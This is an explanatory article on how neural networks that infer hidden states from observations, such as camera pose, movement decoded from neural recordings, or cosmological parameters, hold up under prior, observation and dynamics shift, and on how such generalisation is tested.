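# Out-of-distribution generalisation of models that infer hidden states from observations

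## What does it mean to infer a hidden state, and what can change?

Inferring a hidden state means estimating a quantity that no sensor measures directly, using data that depend on it. A robot estimates its position from a camera image, a brain–computer interface estimates its user's intended movement from neural activity, and a cosmologist estimates how much matter a universe contains from a map of where the matter lies. In all three fields, researchers train neural networks on many observations paired with the correct answers, so that the networks learn to produce the answer from the observation alone. Such a network can be accurate on new data that resemble its training examples. Data are out-of-distribution when they come from a different distribution than the training data, and out-of-distribution generalisation is how accurate the network remains on such data.

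### Hidden states and observations

The model receives data, called the observation x, and infers a quantity called the hidden state z. The state is hidden from the model when it is in use, but during training someone has to know z, either from a separate measurement or because they chose it in a simulation.

For a photograph, the hidden state is the camera pose. *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression* (Sattler, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the camera's position, given by three numbers, and its orientation, both relative to a coordinate frame fixed to the scene. The training set consists of photographs of the scene with known poses, which researchers often compute by reconstructing the scene in 3D from overlapping images.

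For movement, the observations come from electrodes implanted in the brain. In *Association profile conditioning in a set-temporal transformer for cross-session intracortical motor decoding*, Zhang, Mo and colleagues (2026) count the spikes of each recorded unit (a single neuron or an electrode channel) in 20-millisecond bins. The hidden state is the two-dimensional velocity of a cursor in one set of monkey recordings, and the seven-dimensional velocity of a robotic arm and hand in a set of human recordings. A monkey's movement is easy to record alongside its neural activity, so the true velocity is available for training. In clinical systems, the user is cued to attempt a prescribed movement, and the instruction serves as the label.

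The cosmological case uses only simulated data. Villaescusa-Navarro, Genel and colleagues (2021), in *Robust marginalization of baryonic effects for cosmological inference at the field level*, projected slices of thousands of simulated universes, each with its own fractional matter density (Ωm), into mass maps of 256 by 256 pixels. The map is x, and z consists of the matter density and five other simulation parameters. Telescopes cannot observe total-mass maps like these directly, so the study tested a method and did not measure the real universe.

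The observation process, written p(x|z), describes how hidden states produce observations. It is a probability distribution because one state can give many observations. Two photographs from the same spot differ in their clouds and passers-by. Neurons fire irregularly even when the movement repeats exactly, and two simulated universes with equal matter density start from different random conditions and have supernovae of different strength. The prior, p(z), is the distribution of hidden states before anyone makes an observation. In the cosmological simulations, the matter density Ωm ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. For a camera network, the photographer's route determines the prior.

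Bayes' theorem combines the two into the posterior, the distribution of hidden states given an observation:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x)

The estimator is the learned mapping from an observation to a hidden state, or to a distribution over hidden states. It is trained on pairs (z, x), with z drawn from p(z) and x from p(x|z), and the network learns to approximate the relation between them without being given an explicit formula. Its weights therefore combine p(z) and p(x|z) without separating them, which causes most of the problems that arise when conditions change.

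### One value or a distribution

Some estimators return one value. Training them is ordinary regression, and the loss function (the penalty for each error) determines which value comes out. With squared error, the expected loss of an answer a given x is the posterior variance plus the squared distance between a and the posterior mean. Only the distance depends on a, so the best answer is the posterior mean. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) list other loss functions in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference*. A quantile loss, for example, gives a quantile of the posterior, and two quantiles give a rough uncertainty interval.

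Other estimators return a distribution q(z|x) that approximates the posterior. A common method, neural posterior estimation, minimises the average of −log q(z|x) over the training pairs, which trains the network to put high probability on the states that produced each observation. Deistler, Boelts and colleagues (2025), in *Simulation-Based Inference*, illustrate it with a thrown ball. The hidden state is the throwing angle, the observation is the distance, and tailwind and measurement error add noise. They simulated 1,000 throws and trained a network on them. For a distance of 13 metres, the posterior has two separate peaks, because a low throw and a high throw both land there and one in between goes too far.

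The cosmological network was between the two kinds. It returned a mean and a standard deviation for each of its six parameters, which can represent uncertainty but not a distribution with two peaks.

An estimator that outputs a full posterior distribution may not be safer than one that outputs a point estimate. *In-Context Parametric Inference* (2025) compared the two on problems from linear models to shallow neural networks, both in and out of distribution, and the point estimators generally did better, especially in high dimensions. In principle the posterior contains more information than its mean, but that information is useful only if the network approximates the posterior well.

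Most of these estimators perform amortised inference, in which one network, trained in advance, returns the posterior (or a summary of it) for any observation. Older methods start a new computation each time. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues give the example of NASA's Orbiting Carbon Observatory-2, a satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day. Estimating the carbon dioxide behind each one with a physical model takes an exorbitant amount of computing, whereas a trained network needs one quick pass. According to *Simulation-based inference for rapid Bayesian parameter estimation in epidemiological models* (2026), the trained estimator applies to any new observation, provided it is "generated by the same simulator and prior distribution" as the training data. A method that computes afresh lets the user put in a new prior or a corrected model, but a standard amortised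 network has the old ones built in. *PriorGuide* (2025) describes a way to adapt such a network to a new prior after training.

### What can change

Training fixes a joint distribution p(z) p(x|z) over hidden states z and observations x, and either factor can differ when the model is used. *Shift Happens* (2021), which deals with classifiers, defines dataset shift as any change in this joint distribution. For hidden states, it helps to specify which factor has changed.

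Prior shift is a change in how often each hidden state occurs, with the observation process unchanged. Suppose a user trains a decoder by moving a cursor equally often in every direction, then spends the afternoon scrolling up and down a page. The neurons encode each movement as before, but the mix of movements has changed, so an estimator that relies on the old mix will be biased whenever the neural signal is unclear. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that prior shift is also called "label shift" and "target shift".

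Observation shift is a change in how hidden states produce observations. For example, a building looks different in snow even when photographed from the same pose. The change can be more severe in electrode recordings. Zhang and colleagues explain that slight motion of the array relative to the tissue makes some units vanish and others appear between recording days, while units that persist can change how their firing relates to movement. In models trained on simulations, the shift usually comes from the simulation gap, the difference between the simulator that produced the training data and the real process. Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues deliberately created a large gap by training a network on simulated universes with gravity alone and testing it on maps from simulations that also included gas, stars and black holes. The network failed to recover the matter density. A simulation gap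 can also arise outside the observation process. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, divide a simulator into three parts (the program, its noise and its prior) and count an error in any of them as a simulation gap.

Dynamics shift is a change in how the hidden state evolves over time. It matters only for estimators that use temporal information. The matter density of a simulated universe is a fixed setting, so it cannot undergo dynamics shift. A movement decoder, however, usually draws on the recent past. Zhang and colleagues' decoder takes in a window of earlier activity, whose length they set from the temporal structure of each dataset, and then blends each output with the previous one. If a user trains the decoder on slow, smooth reaches and later makes quick reversals, the sequence of velocities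 is new, even though each velocity may have been common in training and the neurons may encode velocity as they did before.

A state or observation can also lie outside the training support, which is the set of states or observations that the training distribution can produce. A universe with Ωm of 0.6 lies outside the range of the cosmological simulations, and a photograph from a balcony lies outside the support of a training set taken at street level. Formally this is the most extreme form of prior shift, since the new prior puts weight where the old one had none. It deserves its own name because Bayes' theorem can reweight the old posterior when the new frequencies are known, but no reweighting can restore a state to which the old posterior gave zero probability. Schmitt and colleagues point out that a network with a limited training budget may also do badly inside the support if the real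 data occupy only a narrow corner of it, because few training examples will come from that corner.

This list omits covariate shift, the machine learning term for a change in p(x) that leaves p(z|x) unchanged. Covariate shift suits problems where the input determines the label. Here the state causes the observation, so a change in either the prior or the observation process will normally change the posterior p(z|x) as well. However, under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, data alone cannot distinguish prior shift from covariate shift.

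In practice, these changes seldom happen one at a time. When a delivery robot goes from summer to winter, the light changes (an observation shift), it takes new routes around the snow (a prior shift) and the ground becomes slippery (a dynamics shift). Switching simulators also changes several things at once. IllustrisTNG and SIMBA, the two main simulation suites that Villaescusa-Navarro and colleagues used, solve different equations by different numerical methods and handle small-scale physics differently. A network trained on either suite could still infer the matter density from the other's maps, but it failed completely on the parameters for supernovae and black holes. The two suites define those parameters differently, so the meaning of the hidden state itself had changed, which none of the categories above quite covers.

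### Interpolation, extrapolation and the reach of a mapping

Interpolation means inferring states that lie between training states, and extrapolation means inferring states beyond them. Extrapolation is harder, but interpolation can also fail. Sattler and colleagues trained two camera-pose networks on images taken along several parallel lines, and the networks placed test images close to the lines without properly filling the gaps between them. The distinction also depends on whether we compare hidden states or observations. If the training photographs were all taken in daylight, a photograph taken at midnight from a street corner they cover well is interpolation in the hidden state z but extrapolation in the observation x.

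Mappings also differ in how widely they are meant to apply. Each camera network in that study outputs a pose in the coordinate frame of one particular scene, so another building requires training another network. A conventional movement decoder is similarly specific to one person's electrodes and to one period of recording, because the same electrode may pick up different neurons a month later. It would be unfair to call such a model a failure at a new site, since its training data could not have included the layout of a new building.

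A general mapping, one meant to work in any environment, usually receives that local information as a second input. Networks for relative pose take a new photograph along with reference photographs of known pose and estimate the offset between them, so one network can train on many scenes. Newer feed-forward 3D models such as DUSt3R and VGGT infer scene structure and camera poses from a handful of images in one pass. However, the poses are expressed in a frame internal to the model, and the user still has to align them with a map, as Quemada-Torres, Jaenal and colleagues (2026) note in *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models*. The neural decoder of Zhang and colleagues also uses a second input. Its weights stay frozen from day to day, and a few labelled trials at the start of each session provide a short description of how every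 unit currently relates to movement. The cosmological network needs no such input, because matter density means the same thing everywhere, but its mapping still depends on the simulator.

### Aliasing

Some errors have nothing to do with changed conditions. Aliasing occurs when two states produce the same observation. If p(x|z₁) and p(x|z₂) are equal for the observation at hand, Bayes' theorem reduces to

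p(z₁|x) / p(z₂|x) = p(z₁) / p(z₂)

and the observation has dropped out. Whatever the estimator does, it can only repeat the odds that held before the photograph was taken. More training data will not help, and neither will a larger network.

Zangeneh, Bruns and colleagues (2023), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Visual Localization in Ambiguous Scenes*, study a staircase whose flights look almost identical. If two landings are three metres apart in height and equally likely, an estimator that minimises average error returns the posterior mean, a point halfway between them where the camera never was, and is wrong by a metre and a half every time. An estimator that returns a distribution can at least put a peak on each landing, provided that its form allows several peaks. True aliasing may be rarer than it looks. When Zangeneh and colleagues examined an existing dataset of supposedly ambiguous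 scenes, they found that a large share of the images contained some unique detail that identified the pose, and they had to record a ceiling of machine-made panels to get a severe case.

More information can resolve the ambiguity. For example, a robot that has just climbed one flight of stairs can use that fact to identify which landing it is on, even if the picture alone is not enough. Quemada-Torres and colleagues apply this idea to vehicles with a particle filter, which tracks many candidate poses, moves each one according to the vehicle's measured motion, and gives more weight to those that match the incoming images.

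A change in the observation process can also create aliasing, as when somebody takes down the one poster that distinguished two corridors. A shift can itself be invisible in the observations. For example, a neuron may keep the same firing statistics from one day to the next while its relation to movement changes. Zhang and colleagues use labelled trials because neural activity recorded without the movements can look the same before and after such a shift.

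## Why can a perfectly trained estimator fail under new conditions?

Training makes an estimator accurate for the prior and observation process that produced its training pairs. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior p(z|x) is proportional to p(x|z) p(z). When either factor changes, the network still returns the old posterior.

Both factors get into the weights through the training objective. Schmitt and colleagues derive the objective of neural posterior estimation from an ideal one, the network's divergence from the true posterior, averaged over the observations it will be used on. Nobody can compute that average, because those observations are scarce and their posteriors unknown, so the method averages over simulated training pairs instead. The simulated average is smallest when the network returns the posterior for exactly the prior and observation process that were simulated. The substitution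 is harmless only if simulated and real observations have the same distribution, which Schmitt and colleagues call a closed-world assumption. Networks that return a single value have the same problem. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software library for amortised inference, gives their objective as an average over such pairs too.

### One estimator under four changes

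A small example shows how large the resulting errors can be. Let the hidden state z be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a sensor return x = z + ε, where the noise ε is independent of z and normal with mean 0 and variance 0.25. Multiplying the two densities and completing the square gives

p(z|x) ∝ exp(−2(x − z)² − z²/2) ∝ exp(−2.5(z − 0.8x)²)

which is a normal distribution with mean 0.8x and variance 0.2. The best estimate is therefore 0.8x. It lies closer to 0 than the reading does, because the prior makes values near 0 more likely.

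Suppose a network has learned this answer exactly, for every x. Now let the sensor have gain g, so that x = gz + ε, let the noise have variance s², and let z have mean m, still with variance 1. The old estimator's error is

0.8x − z = (0.8g − 1)z + 0.8ε

Since z and ε are independent and the average of z² is m² + 1, the mean squared error is

(0.8g − 1)²(m² + 1) + 0.64s²

Under the training conditions (g = 1, m = 0, s² = 0.25), this is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, which matches the variance the network outputs. The table changes one condition at a time. Its last column gives the coverage of the network's 95% interval, the fraction of cases where the true z lies inside it.

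| Change | Error of the old estimator | Best estimate after retraining | Its error | Stated variance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20 | 0.8x | 0.20 | 0.20 | 95% |
| Prior mean 3 | 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56 | 0.8x + 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 73% |
| Noise variance 1 | 0.04 + 0.64 = 0.68 | 0.5x | 0.50 | 0.20 | 71% |
| Gain 2 | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 | 0.47x | 0.06 | 0.20 | 78% |
| Gain −1 | 3.24 + 0.16 = 3.40 | −0.8x | 0.20 | 0.20 | 37% |

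When the prior mean is 3, the estimator still pulls every reading towards 0 instead of 3. Its answers are 0.6 too low on average, and averaging many of them will not remove the bias.

With the noisier sensor, only 0.18 of the network's error comes from using the wrong formula. The other 0.5 would remain even after retraining, because a noisier reading contains less information.

With a gain of 2, the old network's error rises from 0.2 to 0.52, even though the new sensor is better. The signal is now twice as large relative to the noise, so a retrained network would cut the error to 1/17, or about 0.06. Upgrading a sensor without retraining the estimator can therefore make the estimates worse.

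With a gain of −1, the estimator does worse than always answering 0, which needs no sensor and gives an error of 1. The readings still have mean 0 and variance 1.25, as in training, so a detector that examines only the readings would miss the change.

The stated variance is 0.2 in every row because it depends only on the training prior and the training noise, so new conditions don't change it.

### Why the inverse is less stable than the process it inverts

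The sensor in this example follows x = z + ε whatever the distribution of z, but the formula 0.8x depends on that distribution. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) traces this difference to the direction of cause and effect. Causal learning predicts an effect from its cause, and anticausal learning predicts a cause from its effect. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal, because the writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image of a 7. Inferring a hidden state from an observation it produced is anticausal too.

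The argument rests on the assumption that the mechanism turning causes into effects is independent of the distribution of the causes. If the distribution of causes p(z) changes, there is no reason to expect the mechanism p(x|z) to change with it. The posterior p(z|x) does change, because p(z) is one of its factors.

Estimating states from readings is often more complicated than predicting readings from states. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this by adding uniform noise to a uniformly distributed cause. Suppose the cause is a hidden state z between −1 and 1, and the noise is between −0.5 and 0.5. The average reading for a given z is z itself, which gives a straight line. The average state for a given reading follows a line with two bends, because near the ends of the range the prior rules out some of the states that the noise would allow. A reading of 1.2 could come from any z between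 0.7 and 1, so the best estimate is 0.85. If the sensor stays the same but the prior widens to run from −2 to 2, that reading could come from any z between 0.7 and 1.7, and the best estimate becomes 1.2.

Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that their paper proves no theorems, and they cite cases where the independence assumption fails because the prior and the observation process change together. This can happen when someone has selected the data according to an effect of the observed variable. Discarding blurred photographs would be an example, since blur depends on the camera's motion and the light as well as on where the photographer stood. The observation process can also change on its own, and three of the four changes in the table are to the sensor. The argument therefore supports a weaker but still useful claim, that the inverse mapping is affected by every change in the prior as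 well as every change in the observation process.

This suggests learning the forward direction, p(x|z), and then applying Bayes' theorem, as Schölkopf and colleagues recommend. Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, point out that a learned likelihood (the name for p(x|z) when x is fixed and z varies) works with different priors without retraining. In the Gaussian example, if the prior mean changes to 3, a user who has learned the sensor's behaviour can put in the new prior and immediately obtain the new estimate, 0.8x + 0.6. However, as Kühmichel and colleagues explain, the user must then run a sampling algorithm for every new observation, which gives up much of the speed of amortised inference, and learning the likelihood may take more simulations when x has many more dimensions than z. For example, a photograph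 has millions of pixels, while a camera pose has six degrees of freedom. The method also doesn't protect against a changed sensor.

One advantage of the anticausal direction is that observations without labels can help. Janzing and Schölkopf (2015), in *Semi-Supervised Interpolation in an Anticausal Learning Scenario*, observe that the distribution of effects may contain information about how to infer causes from them. If only the prior mean has moved, to some unknown m, the average of the new readings estimates m, and the corrected estimate is 0.8x + 0.2m. But if the readings average 3 because the sensor has started adding 3 to each one, their distribution is the same as under a prior mean of 3, yet the right estimate is 0.8(x − 3), which is 3 lower. Unlabelled data can therefore correct the estimator only if we know which factor changed.

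### Outdated answers and arbitrary answers

So far the network has been a perfect copy of the formula 0.8x. Real networks learn from a finite sample, and this adds a second kind of error. Write a(x) for the network's answer, m₀(x) for the posterior mean under the training model and m₁(x) for the posterior mean under the new conditions. Then

a(x) − m₁(x) = [m₀(x) − m₁(x)] + [a(x) − m₀(x)]

A perfectly trained estimator can fail under new conditions for two reasons. First, inference that is correct for the training conditions can be wrong once those conditions change. Second, the network's output can differ from that inference by almost any amount on inputs for which training supplied no data.

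When the prior mean moves to 3, half of the new readings exceed 3, but only about 4 in 1,000 training readings did. A reading of 6 or more would have appeared about once in 25 million. For a reading of 6, the old formula gives 4.8 and the updated answer is 5.4, so the first bracket is −0.6, the same as for any other reading. The second bracket has no such fixed value, because the network may have had no training readings near 6, in which case no term in its training loss constrained its output there.

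Exact Bayesian computation does not have this second error. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the standard method, draws samples from the posterior by evaluating p(x|z) p(z), which is just as well defined at x = 6 as at x = 1. Kühmichel and colleagues note that a sampler that has converged returns the posterior of the assumed model by construction, however badly the model fits reality. A network's output can drift away from that posterior, and may then not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update. Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025) write in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* that the network's posterior may be arbitrarily far from the analytic one outside the simulated data. In their Gaussian test, the variance of the network's posterior collapsed to zero.

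More simulations would solve this only in some cases. Mishra and colleagues say the approximation becomes perfect with unlimited simulations and a flexible enough network. In the Gaussian example, that would eventually include x = 6, because a normal distribution gives every reading some probability, but it could take billions of simulations. In the uniform example, even an unlimited number would not help, because the training process can never produce a reading above 1.5. Kelly and colleagues also point out that training minimises the average loss over all simulated observations, whereas the user needs accuracy at the one observation actually made. A network can have an excellent average loss and still be inaccurate at a rare x.

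A network's output in regions without training data depends largely on its architecture. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) analyses two-layer networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It proves that, under squared loss and an idealised form of training, the networks' predictions quickly approach a straight line along any direction leading away from the origin. This suits the formula 0.8x, which is a straight line, but would be wrong for most curved functions. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions against carrying such results over to other networks by intuition. In its measurements, a network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged on both sides, although a single GELU unit flattens out on one side and keeps growing on the other.

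MCMC under the old model can also fail when conditions change. With a gain of −1, the readings all fall where training data were plentiful, so the second bracket is close to zero for a well-trained network, and MCMC would give the same error of 3.4. More data can even make exact inference more confidently wrong. Suppose the sensor with gain 2 takes n readings of the same z, and the old model is applied to their average x̄. The posterior mean is 4n x̄/(4n + 1) and the variance is 1/(4n + 1). For z = 1 and a hundred readings averaging 2, the posterior mean is 1.995 with a standard deviation of 0.05. In general, as Kelly and colleagues describe, the posterior under a wrong model concentrates on a "pseudo-truth", the closest approximation to the data that the model can represent. Here the pseudo-truth is 2z, which fits the readings perfectly.

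### What can justify extrapolation

Training data alone cannot determine how the observation process behaves outside the states they cover. Two processes that agree on every training state but differ elsewhere would produce identical training sets, so no algorithm could use the data to choose between them. In *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) state that extrapolation is possible only if the true process belongs to a class in which any two members that agree on the training states also agree on the new ones (up to relabelling the hidden variables). This class has to come from knowledge about the process.

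Suppose an engineer knows that a sensor's reading x depends linearly on the hidden state z, so that x = gz + ε. The engineer can then determine g from readings taken with z between −1 and 1, and use it to predict the sensor's behaviour at z = 10. Knowing only that the response is smooth would not be enough, because smooth functions that agree between −1 and 1 can differ by any amount at z = 10.

Extrapolation can also depend on where noise enters the model. *Engression* (2023) compares noise added before a nonlinear function, as in x = g(z + η), with noise added after it, as in x = g(z) + ε. It proves that, if the noise can take any real value, the first kind of model can extrapolate and the second cannot, unless the class of functions g already extrapolates by itself. Intuitively, noise inside the function pushes some states near the edge of the training range past it, so the data contain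 some information about g beyond that range. The Gaussian sensor adds noise after the function, so extrapolating it depends entirely on the assumption of linearity.

Cameras have a much richer structure. In the standard pinhole model, a point at depth Z and sideways distance X appears at image position fX/Z, where f is the focal length. The formula holds for every camera pose, including those nobody has photographed. A method that has the points' 3D positions can therefore solve for a new pose, whereas a network that maps pixels directly to coordinates has to learn this relationship from examples. But geometry covers only part of the observation process. It determines where a window frame appears in the image, but not how snow changes the frame's appearance.

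Another useful structure is additive composition, in which each part of the hidden state makes its own contribution to the observation and the contributions add up:

f(z₁, z₂) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂)

Imagine images of two balls, each of which can be high or low, and a training set that never shows both high. Additivity determines the missing image from three that the training set does contain:

f(high, high) = f(high, low) + f(low, high) − f(low, low)

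The equation assumes that the heights are known. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove a result for the harder case in which the learner sees only the images. The learner trains an encoder, which maps images to codes, together with a decoder, which maps codes back to images. The theorem assumes the following:

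- The true process f has no noise, is smooth and one-to-one with a smooth inverse, and is a sum of functions of separate blocks of the hidden state.
- The learned decoder has the same properties, and its codes have as many dimensions as the true state. The encoder is continuous.
- f is sufficiently nonlinear: at every training state, the first and second derivatives of the block functions are linearly independent.
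- The training states form a connected region without isolated points or thin strands, and each block function is one-to-one, in the true process and in the learned decoder.
- The encoder and decoder reconstruct the training images exactly.

Under these conditions, each learned block corresponds to one true block, up to reordering and an invertible transformation within the block. The learned decoder also matches the true process on every combination of block values seen individually in training, even if those values never occurred together. This holds because each learned block function equals the corresponding true one plus a constant, and the constants sum to zero.

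Lachapelle and colleagues tested this with the two balls, leaving all images with both balls in the upper half out of training. The additive decoder could generate the missing images, but an unrestricted decoder could not. The codes learned with the additive decoder also tracked the balls' true heights better on those images, scoring 89.5 out of 100, compared with 73.7 for the unrestricted decoder.

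The guarantee covers new combinations of familiar heights but not a ball higher than any in training. It also requires that no ball hide another, because the image would then no longer be the sum of the balls' separate images. The theorem excludes linear processes, because a linear mixture of the blocks would reconstruct the images equally well. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) gives a related guarantee for a different class of models. It covers any target whose features are an affine combination of observed ones (a weighted sum with weights adding to 1, like the 1, 1 and −1 in the equation above). The features can include interactions between attributes.

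These results all constrain the forward process, but an estimator has to invert that process. Brady and colleagues ask whether the same structure could be built directly into the estimator, and conclude that it mostly can't. For an additive process, the forward constraint is that the mixed second derivatives between blocks are zero everywhere. For the inverse, they prove that the first and second derivatives at a given point can be almost anything when the number of observation dimensions is at least the cube of the number of state dimensions. Some structure remains along the surface that the possible images form, but nobody has observed the shape of that surface in the untrained region.

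Brady and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic images of animals against backgrounds. Encoders trained from scratch were almost perfect on familiar combinations. On new pairings of animal and background, the encoders trained with labels were almost never right, and one trained without labels reached 7.9% accuracy. But accuracy was at least 95.9% on new pairs of animals that never overlapped. This fits the theory, because in that case the inverse has a simpler structure too. Two methods that used the learned decoder raised accuracy on new backgrounds without additional data. One adjusted the encoder's first guess until the decoder reproduced the new image. The other trained the encoder on new combinations generated by the decoder.

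Encoders that started from large-scale pretraining also improved considerably, without any structural guarantee. The theory does not rule this out, because it concerns what a designer can impose in advance. A broad enough training set may leave fewer new conditions.

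## How is generalisation to new conditions tested?

Researchers usually test a network on examples set aside at random before training. Those examples share the training set's prior and observation process, so a good score shows only that the network works under its training conditions. To test it under new conditions, researchers can keep a whole environment out of training, change one factor gradually, use data from another source, or compare the network's outputs with an exact posterior.

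### Holding out a whole environment

If photographs of one street appear in both the training and test sets, a network can score well by recognising the street. Keeping the entire street out of training prevents this. PovertyMap similarly keeps entire countries out of training. It is the only regression task in WILDS, a popular collection of datasets for testing models under realistic shifts. The observation is a satellite image with eight channels, seven from the Landsat satellites and one showing lights at night. The hidden state is a survey-based index of how many assets local households own.

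The dataset covers 19,669 places in 23 African countries. *WILDS* (2020) describes five ways of dividing it, called folds. In each fold, about 10,000 training images come from 13 or 14 countries, and about 4,000 test images come from four or five others. Another four or five countries are used for validation, which means choosing settings such as the learning rate. Each fold also has about 1,000 test images from the training countries, for comparison. The correlation between predicted and true wealth is calculated separately for urban and rural places, and the lower of the two correlations is the main score.

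*Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* (Crasto and Rolf, 2025) reports an average score of 0.45 over the five folds for standard training. Three well-known methods designed to handle shifts did slightly worse, at 0.39 to 0.41. The best model in the paper reached 0.57, which Crasto and Rolf describe as 0.04 above the previous record. That lead is modest given the standard error of 0.03. The model also receives each image's coordinates, through a component pretrained on geotagged Flickr photographs. Some of those photographs may come from the held-out countries, which would make these countries less new to the model than intended.

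A low score could also mean that satellite images contain little information about wealth. To check this, *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) trained the same kind of network on data from the target countries. That network scored 0.71, while standard training on other countries scored 0.48. Most of that difference is presumably due to the countries being unfamiliar, while the gap between 0.71 and 1 has other causes.

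A more recent result, from *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), looks much better. A standard network's predictions had a correlation with wealth of 0.868 on new images from the training countries and 0.830 on ten held-out countries. But these figures come from a single fold and pool urban and rural places. Pooling can raise a correlation considerably. Suppose half the places are urban, average urban and rural wealth differ by 2 units, and wealth within each group has a standard deviation of 0.75. A model that detects only whether a place is urban would have a pooled correlation of 0.80, but no correlation with wealth inside either group.

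*Shortcut to Nowhere* (2026) used the same images for a different test. It trained on a subset in which Tanzania supplied 25.2% of the images and Togo 1.6%, then tested on a more even mix of countries. This measures whether a model does poorly in environments that were rare in training, but gives little evidence about how it would do in unseen ones.

Holding out environments is a realistic test, but many things change at once. A new country may have a different distribution of wealth (a prior shift) and different roofs and crops (an observation shift), and the score cannot separate their effects. The number of environments also matters more than the number of images, because four thousand images from five countries still provide only five examples of what a new country can be like.

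### Changing one factor by degrees

A graded test changes one factor by degrees and measures how far it can shift before the model fails. *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on an agent that moves in a plane and has to find a goal it cannot see. The agent infers the goal's location from the rewards from its earlier attempts. In training, all goals lay on a semicircle of radius 0.7 around the origin. Poddar and colleagues then moved the goals outwards without changing the dynamics or observations, so only the prior over goals shifted.

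The agent's normalised return was 0.99 at radius 0.7, which is close to optimal, 0.98 at radius 0.75, and 0.41 at radius 1.0. Every goal beyond 0.7 lies outside the training support, so the result at 0.75 shows that leaving the support need not cause immediate failure. If the agent had been tested at only one radius outside the support, whether it appeared robust would have depended on the radius chosen.

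However, the return depends on both the agent's inference and its actions. At radius 1.0, the agent may have found the right direction but stopped too early, or it may have searched in the wrong place. At 0.75, it may have scored well simply because the old semicircle was close enough. Distinguishing these cases would require measuring where the agent inferred the goal to be.

Changing two factors separately, in steps, can show which one matters more. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) did this for a network that infers a function from example inputs and outputs. The network's normalised error was 0.23 in training conditions. It rose to 0.79 when the outputs were ten times larger, and to 0.77 when the inputs were stretched by a factor of only three. When the inputs were stretched further, the network was hardly better than always answering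 zero.

### Changing the source of the data

Graded tests cover only the factors that somebody thought to vary, whereas testing on a second data source also covers differences that nobody listed. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) took image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which has the same categories but draws its pictures from a different collection. The cosmological networks trained on IllustrisTNG were tested in the same way on maps from SIMBA.

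When a model fails on data from a second source, the cause is hard to identify because the sources differ in many ways. The inference may not be at fault. For example, the two simulation suites define their supernova parameters differently. Success is also limited evidence, because both simulators may be wrong about the real universe in the same way.

### Comparing with an exact posterior

The tests described so far all compare the network's answer with the true state. In small problems, researchers can also compare it with the best possible answer, the exact posterior. Poddar and colleagues give an example that can be worked out by hand. A goal is behind door A, B or C with equal probability, and the agent learns after each attempt whether it chose correctly. After the agent fails at A, the posterior is 1/2 for B and 1/2 for C. After it also fails at B, the posterior is 1 for C.

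Suppose the prior shifts so that the goal is behind B twice as often as behind C. After a failure at A, the correct probabilities are then 2/3 for B and 1/3 for C. A network that still answers 1/2 for each is computing the old posterior perfectly and needs only the new prior. Its answer is outdated, in the sense of the previous section. A network that gives C a probability of 0.9 matches neither posterior, so its answer is arbitrary. With an exact posterior, a tester can measure the two kinds of error separately. Mishra and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their Gaussian test.

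The exact posterior also shows how much error is unavoidable, such as the error that retraining could not remove for the noisier Gaussian sensor. But the method requires a formula for p(x|z) that is simple enough to work with. Nobody has one for street photographs, and a network that passes the three-door test may still fail on them.

### Why trivial baselines matter

A model can look stable under a shift because it has stopped using the observation. Zhu, Qiao and Ran (2026), in *Out-of-distribution Neural Inference in Dynamical Ising Models*, found this in networks that infer which parts of a physical system interact. The system is a kinetic Ising model, a set of simple magnets called spins that influence each other through links. Each spin i has an average magnetisation mᵢ, which changes according to

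dmᵢ/dt = −mᵢ + tanh(βJ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼmⱼ)

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if spins i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, J is the strength of the links, and β is the inverse of the temperature. The observation is the path of all the magnetisations over time. The hidden state is the interaction graph A.

The 12 spins form 66 pairs, 25 of which were linked. A model that always predicts "no link" is therefore right about 41 pairs, or 62.1%.

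Zhu and colleagues trained five networks on 35,000 paths at temperature 1 and tested them on graphs absent from training. The Transformer was the most accurate on familiar graphs and a three-layer convolutional network the least, but the convolutional network did better than the Transformer on new graphs. Its accuracy there also rose from about 56% to about 61% as the training graphs increased from 10 to 50. Because 61% is still below the score for predicting nothing, this rise is not good evidence of progress towards a general rule.

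A second test used the same graphs as in training and varied the temperature from 0.05 to 100. Cooling to 0.05 reduced the Transformer's accuracy from about 90% to 75%, while the convolutional network stayed near 63%. At high temperatures, all five networks fell below 62.1%, and the convolutional network again had the highest accuracy.

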